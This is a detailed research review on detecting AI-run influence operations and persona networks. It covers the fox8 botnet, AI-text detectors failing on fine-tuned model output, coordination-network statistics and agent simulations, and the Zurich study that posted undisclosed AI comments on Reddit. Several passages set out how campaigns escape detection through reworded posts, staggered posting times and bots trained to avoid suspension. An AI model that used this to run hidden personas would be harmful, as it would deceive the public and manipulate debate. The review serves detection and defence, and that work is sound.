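Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested the search against AI-written campaigns hidden among real posts. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels covering the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran, and inserted campaigns of 5 to 20 invented channels. Each invented channel published ten ordinary posts a day and either one or four that pushed a fictional claim. Because they had created the campaigns, they knew which channels a detector should find.

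The search for identical text failed once the model reworded each post. Comparing posts by meaning, with a minimum similarity of 0.85, found campaigns that mentioned their topic often, including some in which half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. It missed campaigns that mentioned their topic rarely, because a persona that mostly chats about football and mentions the port once a day produces very few posts to match.

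The false alarms were also more common for some political perspectives than others. An investigator who checks precision only for the whole port debate could miss that the tool flags far more honest opponents than honest supporters. Checking a sample from each side would help catch this.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran the campaigns in a simulated Telegram where a language model wrote the ordinary posts too. Every detector failed there because the simulated ordinary posts were about 40 times more uniform in meaning than real ones. How a detector does in such a simulation is thus a poor guide to how it will do among real people. The result also suggests that comparing posts by meaning could work less well as more honest users let a model write their posts.

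### A botnet that gave itself away

In 2023, researchers could briefly find AI-run accounts by searching for a phrase. ChatGPT often began its refusals with "as an AI language model", and some operators published whatever it returned. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for that phrase over nearly seven months and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts.

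Yang and Menczer checked 100 of these accounts by hand and found that 76% probably belonged to people who were quoting or sharing ChatGPT's output. But several of the suspicious accounts kept linking to the same three websites, which posed as news outlets, shared an IP address and urged visitors to install dubious software. The researchers then gathered all 1,140 accounts in their data that linked to any of the three sites, and named them the fox8 botnet after one of the sites. The botnet mainly promoted cryptocurrency and used stolen selfies to make its personas look real.

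Searching for the phrase gave the researchers a list of 9,112 accounts, about three quarters of them human. They needed the shared websites to identify the network.

They then tested whether existing tools would have caught the botnet. Botometer, which scored Twitter accounts on more than 1,000 features, detected almost none of it. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, gave the tweets scores near zero. OpenAI's text classifier did better when they averaged its scores over each account's tweets. On a set of 1,140 bots and 1,140 human accounts, it reached an F1 score of 0.84 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect).

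Yang and Menczer then applied the same cutoff to 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, and it labelled 815 of them (41%) as bots. They examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the classifier gave high scores to "thank you" and "amen".

*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has since reached 98.46% accuracy on the fox8 data by combining text, profile and behaviour. This result also calls for caution, because half the accounts in that set are bots and the human tweets predate ChatGPT by years. A classifier could score well partly by telling old tweets from new ones, or tweets about cryptocurrency from tweets about anything else.

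Searching for refusals finds only careless operators, because a refusal appears in public only if the model declines a request and nobody checks the output before it is posted. Yang and Menczer expected operators to start filtering out these messages or to switch to models without safeguards, which would produce fewer refusals. The refusals also gave a skewed picture of the botnet. Of the 1,205 self-revealing tweets, 81% were refusals to write harmful content, but harmless requests seldom trigger a refusal, so nobody can tell from this figure what share of the botnet's output was harmful. The search still takes almost no effort and a hit is a good lead, but finding no hits is very weak evidence that no such botnet is present.

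### Detectors of AI-written text on short posts

AI-text detectors look for statistical patterns, such as word choices that are unusually predictable under a language model. A 15-word post contains few such choices. Performance also depends heavily on which model wrote the post. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) showed this with tweets on 11 contentious topics, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine.

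They compared tweets by ordinary GPT-4o with tweets by a version they had further trained on real tweets. The table gives the share of tweets each method classified correctly. Guessing would score 50% on the three software tests.

| Method | Ordinary GPT-4o | GPT-4o further trained on tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on that same model's output | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero | 94.5% | 49.4% |
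| Binoculars, a free detector | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

GPTZero went from very good to useless. The detector in the top row kept some of its accuracy, but only because the researchers could train it on examples from the model they wanted to detect. Investigators rarely have such examples, and training on the output of closely related models worked less well. A vendor who reports 95% accuracy may be right, but only for operators who use a well-known model without modifying it.

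Results were even worse on posts about disasters. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) tested 14 combinations of detection method and language model on 3,000 real posts and on new posts that a small open-weight model wrote from the same facts. Every combination performed close to chance. Zhou and Zhan set the cutoffs on separate data so that about 5% of human posts would be wrongly flagged. At those cutoffs, the detector with the best recall caught only 3.6% of the machine-written posts and wrongly flagged 5.5% of the human ones.

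OSM-Det, a detector built for social media, flagged 39.0% of the AI posts and 37.8% of the human posts at its standard setting. If those rates held for accounts in the port debate, it would flag 39 personas and about 3,740 honest accounts. About 1% of the flagged accounts would be personas, which is no better than picking accounts at random.

Retraining part of OSM-Det on disaster posts raised its score from 0.52 to 0.82 in Zhou and Zhan's tests. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random AI post above a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a crude program that looked only at seven surface features, such as word count and the presence of hashtags, also did well. Some of those features were accidents of how the researchers had built the data, such as a stray retweet marker that appeared in 10.8% of the AI posts and none of the human ones. On the comparison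 between original human posts and plain factual AI posts, the retrained detector's score fell from 0.73 to 0.59 once the researchers removed the surface clues. A detector's high score is hard to interpret unless its developers have checked how much it depends on such clues.

Both studies used old generators, and detectors may also have improved since then. Neither study suggests that text from newer models would be easier to catch.

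### Why AI writing is not evidence of deception

Even a perfect detector would show only that a model produced the words. Zhou and Zhan point out that a disaster victim may use a model to correct grammar or translate a plea for help, and that a model can accurately restate an official warning while a person spreads a false rumour. Dawkins and colleagues make a similar point about people writing in a second language, and warn that detectors may wrongly flag some groups more often than others. In the port debate, the people wrongly accused could easily be immigrant dockworkers who asked a chatbot to tidy their English.

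Light editing by a model may be only a small problem for detectors. When Zhou and Zhan had a model correct only the spelling, grammar and punctuation of human posts, the detectors' scores barely changed, though about half the posts needed no corrections. They did not test translation or heavier rewriting, which alter far more of the text.

An account can be part of an influence operation even if a person writes its posts, as the Internet Research Agency's staff did. An AI-text detector's score is therefore most useful as supporting evidence. One resident's polished style needs no explanation, but if 60 accounts that claim to be unconnected residents all switch to the same model's style in the same week, that coincidence does need explaining.

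### How the 2023 forecast has turned out

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, January 2023) predicted that language models would make propaganda harder to discover. Investigators had often exposed campaigns by finding repeated text, but a model could write a different message for every account. The researchers, from Georgetown University, OpenAI and Stanford, expected detection systems to switch to other signals.

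In Antonakaki and Ioannidis's experiment, a reworded campaign escaped a search for identical text. A Kenyan operator used the same ability in practice by having Claude write batches of 50 different tweets. Schroeder and colleagues describe detectors for "copy-paste" bots as outdated, and hope instead to find accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent.

Operators have been slower to change than the forecast might suggest. The roughly 70 fabricated news sites that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency published near-identical articles within three minutes of one another, even though their operator had access to a capable model. Copying is easy, and an operator who expects no one to look has little reason to avoid it. The move away from copied text also began before ChatGPT. Goldstein and colleagues noted that some well-resourced state propagandists had already moved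 from networks of repetitive bots to more developed personas run by people, and the Venezuelan network was rewording and translating its messages by 2021. Language models made such variety easier to produce for operators with fewer resources.

It is impossible to tell from the published cases how many operations now avoid copied text altogether, because those that vary their wording well are the least likely to be among them. The prediction about other signals has held up better, since investigators increasingly rely on timing, network links and the operators' own records. If a search of the port debate found no copied sentences, that would be evidence against a crude campaign, but almost no evidence against one whose posts were written by a model.

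## Finding coordination among accounts that write differently

If each of the 100 port personas writes its own text, an investigator can still compare what the personas do. Two accounts can reply to the same people, share the same material and post at the same hours without ever using the same sentence. Researchers record these matches in a coordination network, where each point is an account and a link between two points means that the accounts behaved more alike than unrelated accounts normally would.

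### How to build a coordination network

The standard method comes from Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2021), who described it in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*. In the port debate, an investigator would apply it like this:

1. Choose a trace, such as the web pages that accounts share.
2. Record how often each account shared each page.
3. Measure how similar the records of every two accounts are.
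4. Estimate how much similarity chance would produce, and keep only the links that chance doesn't easily explain.
5. Look for clusters of linked accounts and read their timelines.

Pacheco and colleagues looked for coordinated Twitter accounts in five ways, none of which requires two accounts to write the same words. They searched for accounts that had used the same handle (the changeable name after the @ sign) at different times. They also compared images posted about the Hong Kong protests, sequences of hashtags around US elections, retweets about the Syrian civil war, and posting times in a case of cryptocurrency manipulation.

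Sharing an obscure page is better evidence than sharing a famous one, so researchers usually give each page a weight of

ln(1 + N / n),

where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that shared the page. If 5,000 of the 10,000 accounts shared the city's own page about the port, its weight is 1.1. A blog post that 20 accounts shared has a weight of 6.2. Each account then becomes a list of weighted counts, and software compares the lists by cosine similarity. The weight enters once for each account, so a match on the blog post adds about 32 times as much to the top of that fraction as a match on the city's page.

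### How much similarity chance would produce

A fixed similarity cutoff can make busy honest accounts look suspicious, because two accounts that each share 500 pages a month will overlap a good deal by chance, while two that each share ten probably won't. Antonakaki and Ioannidis had this problem on Telegram, where raw counts of matching messages ranked large news channels above the campaigns the researchers had planted. They fixed it by dividing each count by the two channels' volume of posts.

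Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, use a more careful correction. Imagine a table with one row for every time an account used a hashtag. They keep the column of accounts as it is and shuffle the column of hashtags. Every account is then as active as before and every hashtag as popular, but who used what is random. Shuffling everything for every comparison would take too much computing, so they approximate it with 100,000 random draws for each combination of activity levels. The p-value of a pair is

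p = (1 + number of draws at least as similar as the real pair) / (1 + 100,000).

In data on a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts had almost the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74. Fewer than 1% of the random draws were that similar for the less active pair, compared with over 90% for the more active pair. The typical similarity between two equally active accounts by chance alone rose from about 0.2 at ten hashtag uses to above 0.9 at 500. Readers can therefore learn very little from a similarity score unless they also know how active the accounts were.

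### 50 million pairs and 500 false links

The 10,000 accounts in the port debate make 10,000 × 9,999 / 2, or about 50 million, pairs. Even if two unconnected accounts had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching on shared pages, the test would yield about 500 false links. That 1 in 100,000 chance is also the smallest p-value that Silva and colleagues' 100,000 draws can return for a single trace.

Each of those 500 links joins two accounts, so together they would involve about 950 different accounts, nearly all of them honest. Flagging every account with at least one link would therefore give a precision of about 10% even if it caught all 100 personas.

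A second trace helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose people joined the platform at a steady rate over ten years. The chance that two strangers registered in the same week is then about 1 in 520. Registration week is useless alone, because it would link some 96,000 pairs by chance, but requiring accounts to match on both registration week and shared pages removes almost every false link.

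| What two accounts must have in common | False links expected |
|---|---|
| Shared pages | 500 |
| Shared pages and creation week, if the two are independent | 1 |
| Shared pages and creation week, if a fifth of the accidental page matches also share a week | 100 |

The situation in the last row arises easily. When the city announces the port plan, some residents join the platform to argue about it, and many of them share the same petition. The announcement explains both the similar join dates and the shared petition, so the second match adds much less evidence than it seems to. Matching hashtags and web pages pose a similar problem when a campaign's "share" button fills in both. Silva and colleagues multiply p-values across retweets, hashtags and web addresses, but warn that the product is not a true p-value because the traces aren't independent. Two values of 0.01 multiply to 0.0001, but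 if one button produced both matches, the evidence is barely stronger than a single 0.01.

An investigator can check whether two traces of coordination overlap by measuring how often accounts in an older, probably honest debate match on both. If accounts match on both far more often than expected from the rate for each trace alone, the traces overlap and shouldn't count as two separate pieces of evidence.

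Requiring two traces also loses real links. The 100 personas make 4,950 pairs. If 60% of pairs match on pages and half of those also match on creation week, 1,485 links remain, which is plenty to reveal a cluster. Far fewer links would remain if the operator's accounts were created in many different years.

Clusters are much better evidence of coordination than single links. If 500 links fell at random among 10,000 accounts, we would expect only about 0.0002 trios in which all three accounts were linked to one another. A dense group of 40 accounts therefore almost certainly did not form by chance. It may still have an innocent cause, such as a petition that all of them shared.

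### Results on nine real operations

Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine operations that a platform had already identified, each with a comparison group of ordinary accounts. Their best version combined evidence from all three traces and all of an account's links. On average, it ranked an operation's account above an ordinary one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

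Scores for individual operations varied greatly around the average. The score was close to 100% for a Venezuelan operation and 97% for the Cuban one, but only 34% for one of the Iranian operations, where the ordinary accounts looked more coordinated than the fake ones. An investigator can't know in advance which of these a new case will resemble.

The scores also leave out many accounts. To be included, an account needed at least ten posts with the relevant trace and at least ten different items that other accounts had also used. By the paper's counts, only about 4,900 of the roughly 9,800 operation accounts qualified. In the Chinese operation, 124 of 699 did. An operation that spreads its work over many quiet accounts could keep most of them out of the network. All nine operations also predate ChatGPT, so the results don't show how well the method works on personas run by a language model.

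### Traces that survive rewording

Rewriting a post usually changes only its words, but spreading posts over the day weakens any evidence of coordination that depends on timing.

| Trace | Effect of rewording | Effect of varied posting times | Innocent reason for a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting within minutes of each other | None | Destroys it | A news alert |
| Shared web pages | None, if the pages stay in the posts | Small, unless the search uses a short time window | A popular article or petition |
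| Common targets, meaning the same people or posts to answer or re-share | None | Small | A well-known politician |
| Joint changes of theme | Small | Small, if the comparison is by week | An event in the news |
| Creation dates | None | None | An event that brings in new users |
| Mutual support, such as re-sharing each other's posts | None | Small | Friendship or a common cause |

Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested searches for synchronised posting and shared web addresses on their planted Telegram campaigns. When a campaign's channels posted within five minutes of one another, the search for synchronised posting ranked them above ordinary channels at least 95% of the time, but it did no better than guessing when they spread their posts over six hours. The search for shared web addresses worked perfectly when the posts carried a common address but was useless otherwise.

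Widening the time window from two minutes to six hours would catch the staggered posts, but it would also produce 180 times as many accidental matches between accounts that post once a day at random times. Two such accounts have a 1 in 720 chance of landing in the same two-minute slot and a 1 in 4 chance of landing in the same six-hour block. Schroeder and colleagues also expect varied posting rhythms to defeat detectors that look for synchrony.

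Common targets should remain detectable for longer, because a campaign against the mayor has to mention the mayor somewhere. Pacheco and colleagues expected hashtags to survive paraphrasing, and a similar argument applies, since a campaign must use a hashtag to appear under it. But honest campaigners share targets and hashtags too, so the durability of these signals doesn't make them any better at distinguishing influence operations from honest campaigns.

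Joint changes of theme, such as a simultaneous switch from jobs to safety, are a promising but largely untested sign of coordination. Antonakaki and Ioannidis didn't test for them, but they conclude that separating a campaign from the channels it has persuaded will require account history, changes in network position and the direction of influence. Creation dates are part of that history, but many real operations use old accounts, so a wide spread of dates doesn't rule out coordination.

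### Do AI agents coordinate without instruction?

Orlando and colleagues report that language-model agents can organise themselves "even without human guidance". The paper's main text says that none of the 10 campaign agents in their simulation received explicit guidelines for coordinating, but its appendix says that the prompt naming an agent's teammates added explicit instructions for coordinating. So only the first condition, in which the agents had a common goal but didn't know their teammates, tests coordination without instruction.

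Even when campaign agents did not know who their teammates were, 82% of their re-shares went to teammates, who made up only 18% of the other accounts (9 of 49). This may be because only the campaign agents knew the campaign's hashtag at first, so an agent looking for posts that promoted it would mostly have found its teammates'. The share of re-shares going to teammates rose to 96% when the agents knew who their teammates were, and was 94% when they also agreed on a strategy. Comments were less concentrated, with 48%, 63% and 65% going to teammates in the same three conditions.

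The simulation is good evidence that agents with a shared goal can produce a visible pattern of mutual support without anyone giving orders. It is weaker evidence that this pattern identifies an influence operation. The 40 ordinary agents had no campaign of their own, so the simulation doesn't show how the campaign agents would compare with a group of honest activists who share a favourite hashtag. The campaign also had only ten agents, few enough to re-share one another constantly, whereas a hundred could spread their support more thinly.

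Other simulations provide less evidence about spontaneous coordination. In Olejnik and colleagues' *IO Factory*, the researchers built in the coordination by having a hidden manager guide the accounts. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) reports that individual AI messages looked organic and that the influence appeared only in the overall distribution of opinion. Adding 80 opposing agents raised the proportion against capitalism by 33.2% in one simulation. Researchers can detect such a shift by comparing runs with and without the added agents, but nobody can observe how the port debate would have gone without the personas.

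*On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes a four-week contest in which people organised the bots. In it, 108 student teams from 18 Australian universities ran AI-driven bots to sway a fictional election among 4,000 AI citizens, producing about 7 million posts. Students later gave 44 descriptions of their strategies, eight of which involved specialised roles, such as "attractor" accounts and "booster" accounts that amplified them. Accounts in the same operation can look quite different when they have different roles, but the boosters would still share targets, so a search for common targets should connect the boosters.

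In seven other descriptions, students said they had abandoned subtle influence for spam because the scoring rewarded volume. Real operators whose clients judge them by engagement figures may be tempted to do the same, and a spamming network is much easier to find.

### Detectors trained on AI-run accounts

Another approach skips the network and trains a classifier on accounts already known to be AI-run. TRACE-Bot, by Wang and colleagues, is a recent example. It uses three kinds of data:

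- **Profile:** the name, biography, creation date, follower counts and settings.
- **Behaviour:** the order in which an account publishes original posts, retweets and replies. The software writes this as a string of letters and compresses it, since a repetitive string shrinks more than a varied one.
- **Tweets:** scores from two detectors of AI-written text.

Wang and colleagues tested it on the fox8 data and on BotSim-24, a simulated network with 1,906 bots and 1,000 humans. They also removed parts of the data to see how much each part contributed.

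| Data available to the classifier | Accuracy on fox8 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Profile, behaviour and tweets | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Behaviour and tweets | 92.8% | 78.3% |
| Behaviour only | 88.2% | 55.0% |

Profile information alone worked as well as the full TRACE-Bot system on one dataset and better on the other. TRACE-Bot's success therefore mainly shows that the bots in these two datasets had recognisable profiles. One account that Wang and colleagues discuss had a display name and biography full of cryptocurrency terms. Such terms wouldn't help detect an account posing as a retired crane driver.

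The classifier would also flag many honest people in the port debate. Its precision and recall on fox8 imply that it wrongly flagged about 4 of the 228 human accounts in the test. At that rate, it would flag about 174 of the 9,900 honest accounts along with 99 personas, so about 36% of the accounts it flagged would be personas. This assumes that it would detect the port personas as easily as the bots it was trained on.

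Wang and colleagues did not test their classifier on accounts that changed after training. They split each dataset at random, so the classifier learned from some members of the fox8 botnet and was tested on others. Their robustness tests varied the amount of training data and the ratio of bots to humans, but did not change the bots themselves.

The same paper shows that a detector's score can carry over poorly from one dataset to another. BotMoE, an earlier detector, scored 93% on fox8 but 66% on BotSim-24, and SEBot dropped from 93% to 60%. CACL, which compares accounts partly through their connections, scored 98% and 97%. Wang and colleagues also mention LLM-BotGuard and BotDMM, two other detectors built for AI-run accounts, but do not compare them.

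Unlike the accounts in BotSim-24, a real operator's accounts change in response to detection. Suppose a platform trains a classifier on port personas it caught in March and removes everything that matches. The personas still active in April are the ones the classifier missed, and the operator will probably make new ones that resemble them. The March score then no longer shows how well the classifier detects the operator's current accounts. A more informative test would train a detector on an operation's accounts from before a removal and try it on the same operator's later accounts. Such data are scarce because someone has to catch the operator twice, and Silva and colleagues complain that most platforms now share very little.

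### Telling an operation from a grassroots campaign

Honest campaigners do nearly everything that a coordination network is designed to detect. Suppose a residents' group emails its members on Tuesday evening, asking them to answer the mayor's latest post and share a report on dredging, and 150 of them do so within an hour. Because they share a target, a web page and a time, the residents would form the largest cluster in the network, with 11,175 linked pairs. That is more than twice as many as the 100 personas could form even if all of them matched.

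People's posts can also synchronise without any email. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) attributes much organic synchronisation to viral trends, emotional contagion and shared identity. So neither a burst of posts nor a common target is enough to distinguish an operation from organic activity. Accounts changing theme together isn't enough either if news explains the change, and mutual support is normal among friends. Recent creation dates are also weak evidence, because controversies attract new users.

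According to *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025), researchers have had much more success in detecting coordination than in telling authentic coordination from inauthentic. The residents and the personas differ in who owns the accounts, but they may have done the same things, and the network records only what accounts did. A better similarity measure therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

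To help tell a real campaign from an influence operation, an investigator can look for a call to action. A real campaign often has a public petition, a named organiser or members who will say where they heard about it. Finding the call to action explains the burst of posts, but not finding one proves little, since many honest groups organise in private chats.

Behaviour unrelated to the issue is more useful. Residents who agree about the port will usually disagree about football, follow different people and go quiet at different times. If 60 accounts that support one another over the port also do so on an unrelated election and then a soft drink, the port can't be what connects them. One group in the Venezuelan network, for instance, promoted both drinks brands and Mexican politicians. Ordinary chatter is much weaker evidence that an account is genuine, because a language model can write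 that too.

Comparison with a known grassroots campaign also helps. If last year's protest against a school closure produced clusters just as dense, density is no reason to suspect the port's opponents. Silva and colleagues point to earlier research in which a suitable comparison group changed the conclusion about alleged coordination. This method may stop working, because Schroeder and colleagues expect operators to train swarms to reproduce the statistical patterns of genuine mobilisation. Evidence that the people behind the accounts don't exist, or that one operator controls them all, has to come from outside the network, such as from hosting and registration records.

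Many real clusters will include real people as well as AI personas. Olejnik and colleagues describe "cyborg propaganda", in which real people publish AI content that someone else has shaped centrally. The accounts are genuine but the messages are coordinated, so whether this counts as deception depends on what the participants disclose. A successful operation will also attract real supporters who repeat its claims. In one of Antonakaki and Ioannidis's simulations, 15 ordinary channels took up a planted story, and the detector flagged 11 of them as part of the campaign. It also flagged about half of the other ordinary channels, so the experiment can't show how much supporting the story contributed. Still, a platform that removes a whole cluster could plausibly also remove residents whom the operation persuaded.

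## Judging single accounts by their conversations, user reports and classifiers

A coordination network can leave out quiet personas and include real residents, so the investigator also has to judge each account individually, using its history, other users' suspicions and classifier scores.

### Reading an account's history

An investigator checking the supposed retired crane driver would read all his posts in order and list everything he claims about himself, with dates. If he says in March that he worked at the port for thirty years and in May that he first moved to the area in 2015, at least one claim is false. The investigator can also check some claims against outside facts, such as whether the port had the crane he describes when he says he drove it.

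His replies deserve more attention than his posts, because an operator can prepare a post in advance but has to write a reply in response to whatever a stranger has just said. If a resident asks which gate the night shift used, a former dock worker could probably answer, but a language model would have to make something up.

A clear contradiction shows only that part of an account's biography is false. Real people also exaggerate, joke and change details to protect their privacy. A lack of contradictions is also weak evidence that an account is genuine, since an AI persona with stored notes can stay consistent.

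Olejnik suggests more active checks for teams that investigate such accounts. They could compare an account's one-off replies with its longer exchanges, ask about details it gave in earlier threads, and rephrase a question over several turns to see whether its position changes. He did not try these checks on any account. A persona with good records of its earlier threads could answer questions about them, while a real person might forget the details or refuse to be questioned by a stranger. The operator could also realize from the questions that someone is investigating.

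### Whether a persona is too consistent

Olejnik also suggests that a persona might be detectable, without any contact with the account, by being more consistent than a person would be.

He based this on an experiment with eight personas, each a short description giving a political position, a communication style, a tone and an instruction such as "disagree" or "sceptical". Four models wrote replies as each persona in 180 threads from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. All four models were small enough to run on a good personal computer, and one is built into Google's Chrome browser. In each thread, every model wrote one reply per persona to the original post and another to the comment that the poster had found most convincing, which makes 8 × 180 × 4 × 2 = 11,520 replies.

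A separate copy of Qwen3-30B, one of those models, scored every reply from 1 to 5 for how well its style, tone and politics fitted the persona. The four models' averages ranged from about 3.9 to 4.4, and the choice of persona mattered much more than the choice of model. None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal, so a search for refusal phrases, the method that exposed the fox8 botnet, would have found nothing.

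For the four personas that were far left or far right, Olejnik counted a reply as extreme if the scoring model rated its political intensity as strong and detected an explicit partisan cue, such as a nationalist or revolutionary theme.

| Model | Extreme replies to the original post | Extreme replies to the winning comment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano | 49.4% | 76.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.5% | 85.4% |
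| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 43.3% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 42.4% | 69.2% |

All four models were more extreme when replying to a counter-argument, so an investigator who reads only an account's top-level posts may see only its mildest writing. The averages hide large differences between personas. In replies to the winning comment, the aggressive, sarcastic far-right persona was extreme at least 94% of the time with every model, while the empathetic, analytical one was extreme 37% to 67% of the time, depending on the model.

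No human rater checked these scores. When the scoring model judged a reply to the winning comment, it also saw that comment, which may have affected its ratings. People also get heated in arguments, so escalation alone can't distinguish a persona from an angry resident.

Each persona's ideology score varied little across topics, models and both kinds of reply, which is evidence of excessive consistency. For the typical persona, the standard deviation was about 6% of the average, or roughly 0.2 points on an average of 4. This figure ranged from 3.5% for the steadiest persona to 23% for the least steady. However, the score could not go above 4.6, so strongly partisan personas had little room to vary upwards.

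Olejnik did not test this sign on real people's accounts. A test would score a few hundred regular users the same way to see how many are just as steady. Some surely would be, such as a union official who has fought port privatisation for twenty years. The experiment also generated each reply from a separate prompt, so the results show steadiness across topics but not over weeks of use.

However, a study by Kovač and colleagues, which Olejnik cites, found that most language models express less stable values than people do, especially when they play a character. If that holds for the port personas, a search for excessive consistency could flag committed residents and miss the personas. Until this sign has been tested, I would give it almost no weight in a finding about a named account.

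### The undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran 34 AI accounts on the same forum without telling its members. Their unpublished abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of the system, with each post assigned to one at random:

- **Generic:** the models saw only the post.
- **Personalised:** they also received a guess at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the poster's history.
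- **Community aligned:** a model further trained on past successful comments wrote the reply.

A researcher read every comment before it was posted, so the accounts were not fully automatic. The team measured success in deltas, the symbols that posters award to comments that changed their view.

| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
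| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Community aligned | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The gap between the AI comments and the human baseline is large, but the experiment did not randomise that comparison. It randomised only which AI version answered each post, and the human baseline came from people who chose to comment. The researchers report that the AI's advantage remained after they accounted for how quickly it replied.

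They also commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only the 478 that were not later deleted. If unimpressed posters were more likely to delete their posts, the published rates are too high. Assuming three groups of equal size, the 478 posts produced about 70 deltas. Even if the deleted posts would have added none, the rate would be 6.6% of all 1,061, still about twice the human rate. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a broader count of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%. So the AI comments probably earned deltas more often than the average human comment, though perhaps not six times as often. There was no detectable difference between personalised and generic comments.

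### Whether anyone noticed

According to the abstract, users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments", but some may have had suspicions and kept quiet, because the forum's rules seem to have normally discouraged such accusations. When the moderators announced the experiment in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), they explained that Rule 3 did not stop members from discussing the fake accounts there.

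Reddit's own systems did better. A spokesperson said in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward. Administrata's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that automated spam filters had "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other users. That fits the moderators' list of 13 accounts that were still active.

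Reddit's filters had a recall of about 62% on accounts that no user had publicly questioned. Nobody outside Reddit can calculate their precision, because the company has not said how it identified the accounts or how many genuine users the same filters hid. Outside investigators also lack the login and network records that a platform can use, so they shouldn't expect to match that recall from comments alone.

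The comments may still contain clues. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed an archive of 1,532 comments, using a language model to label the rhetoric and people to check samples of the labels. They found that 43% of comments claimed a personal identity or experience, 75% appealed to outside sources such as laws or studies, and 93% contained disagreement or correction. In earlier studies of the forum, most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority. Jaidka and Ahmed call this contrast a "discursive signature" of the covert agents.

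That label is premature, because the human figures come from other studies and other threads. The paper says a comparison within the same threads is still needed. The forum's rules also require every direct reply to a post to challenge some part of it, so anyone following them would disagree at a very high rate.

The identity claims look more useful for reading an account's history. The archive has 657 comments with such claims from 33 accounts, or about 20 per account, and an investigator could check each account's claims against each other. Jaidka and Ahmed labelled each comment separately, so their figures don't show how often an account contradicted itself.

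### The objections and the fate of the paper

The accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The CMV Mod Team objected that nobody had consented to being manipulated or profiled, and that the forum bans undisclosed AI content. They also objected that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" in their approved plan to personalised ones without going back to the ethics commission. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion without unwitting participants by using a downloaded copy of the forum.

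The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler calls the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she has seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether members will still trust that they are talking to people, and whether the forum can serve its purpose if they don't.

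The university's ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. Afterwards the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but at first argued that the insights were too important to suppress. The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and, according to Research Live, permanently stopped using the data. Reddit banned the remaining accounts and announced legal demands. As a result, only a short abstract and an archive of comments are available from the best-known field test of whether people notice AI accounts, and outsiders can't check how the team handled the deleted posts.

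### How well people pick out bots

In a controlled experiment, researchers know which accounts are fake, so they can measure how accurately people identify them, which was not possible in the Reddit episode. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier tests of this kind. When people named an account as a bot, they were typically wrong more often than right. Heavy use of social media did not reliably help and may have made people overconfident.

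The bots in most of those tests did not adapt. La Gatta and colleagues therefore used data from a five-day experiment on DartPost, a social network built for research. The experiment had 225 participants from the United States and 80 bots, which ran four campaigns on subjects such as a wealth tax and the safety of genetically modified food. The bots' software was trained with reinforcement learning in simulations that rewarded influence and penalised suspension by an automatic detector. Every day, participants listed the accounts they suspected. They could earn a bonus for accuracy but never learned whether they were right.

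Only 86 of the 225 recruits took part actively, and 32 of them did so every day. They reported 77 accounts, 42 of which were bots. No one reported the other 38 bots, though some may have been dormant, since each campaign began with five active bots and fifteen in reserve.

| Reports against an account | Number of accounts | Share that were bots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 228 | 17% |
| 1 | 30 | 47% |
| 2 | 19 | 63% |
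| 4 | 7 | 86% |

A single report may have indicated only that an account was active. Bots' share of the accounts with one report was nearly double their 26% share of all accounts, but the full set included 139 recruits who were not active, and few people would report a silent account. Among the 80 bots and the 86 active recruits, 48% were bots, almost the same as the share among accounts with one report. Several reports look more informative, although the last row rests on seven accounts.

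When La Gatta and colleagues gave more weight to accurate reporters, precision rose from 58% to 67% and recall fell from 53% to 51%. But they calculated each person's accuracy from the same experiment, so the weights were based partly on the answers used to test them. A platform would first have to measure its reporters' accuracy on earlier cases.

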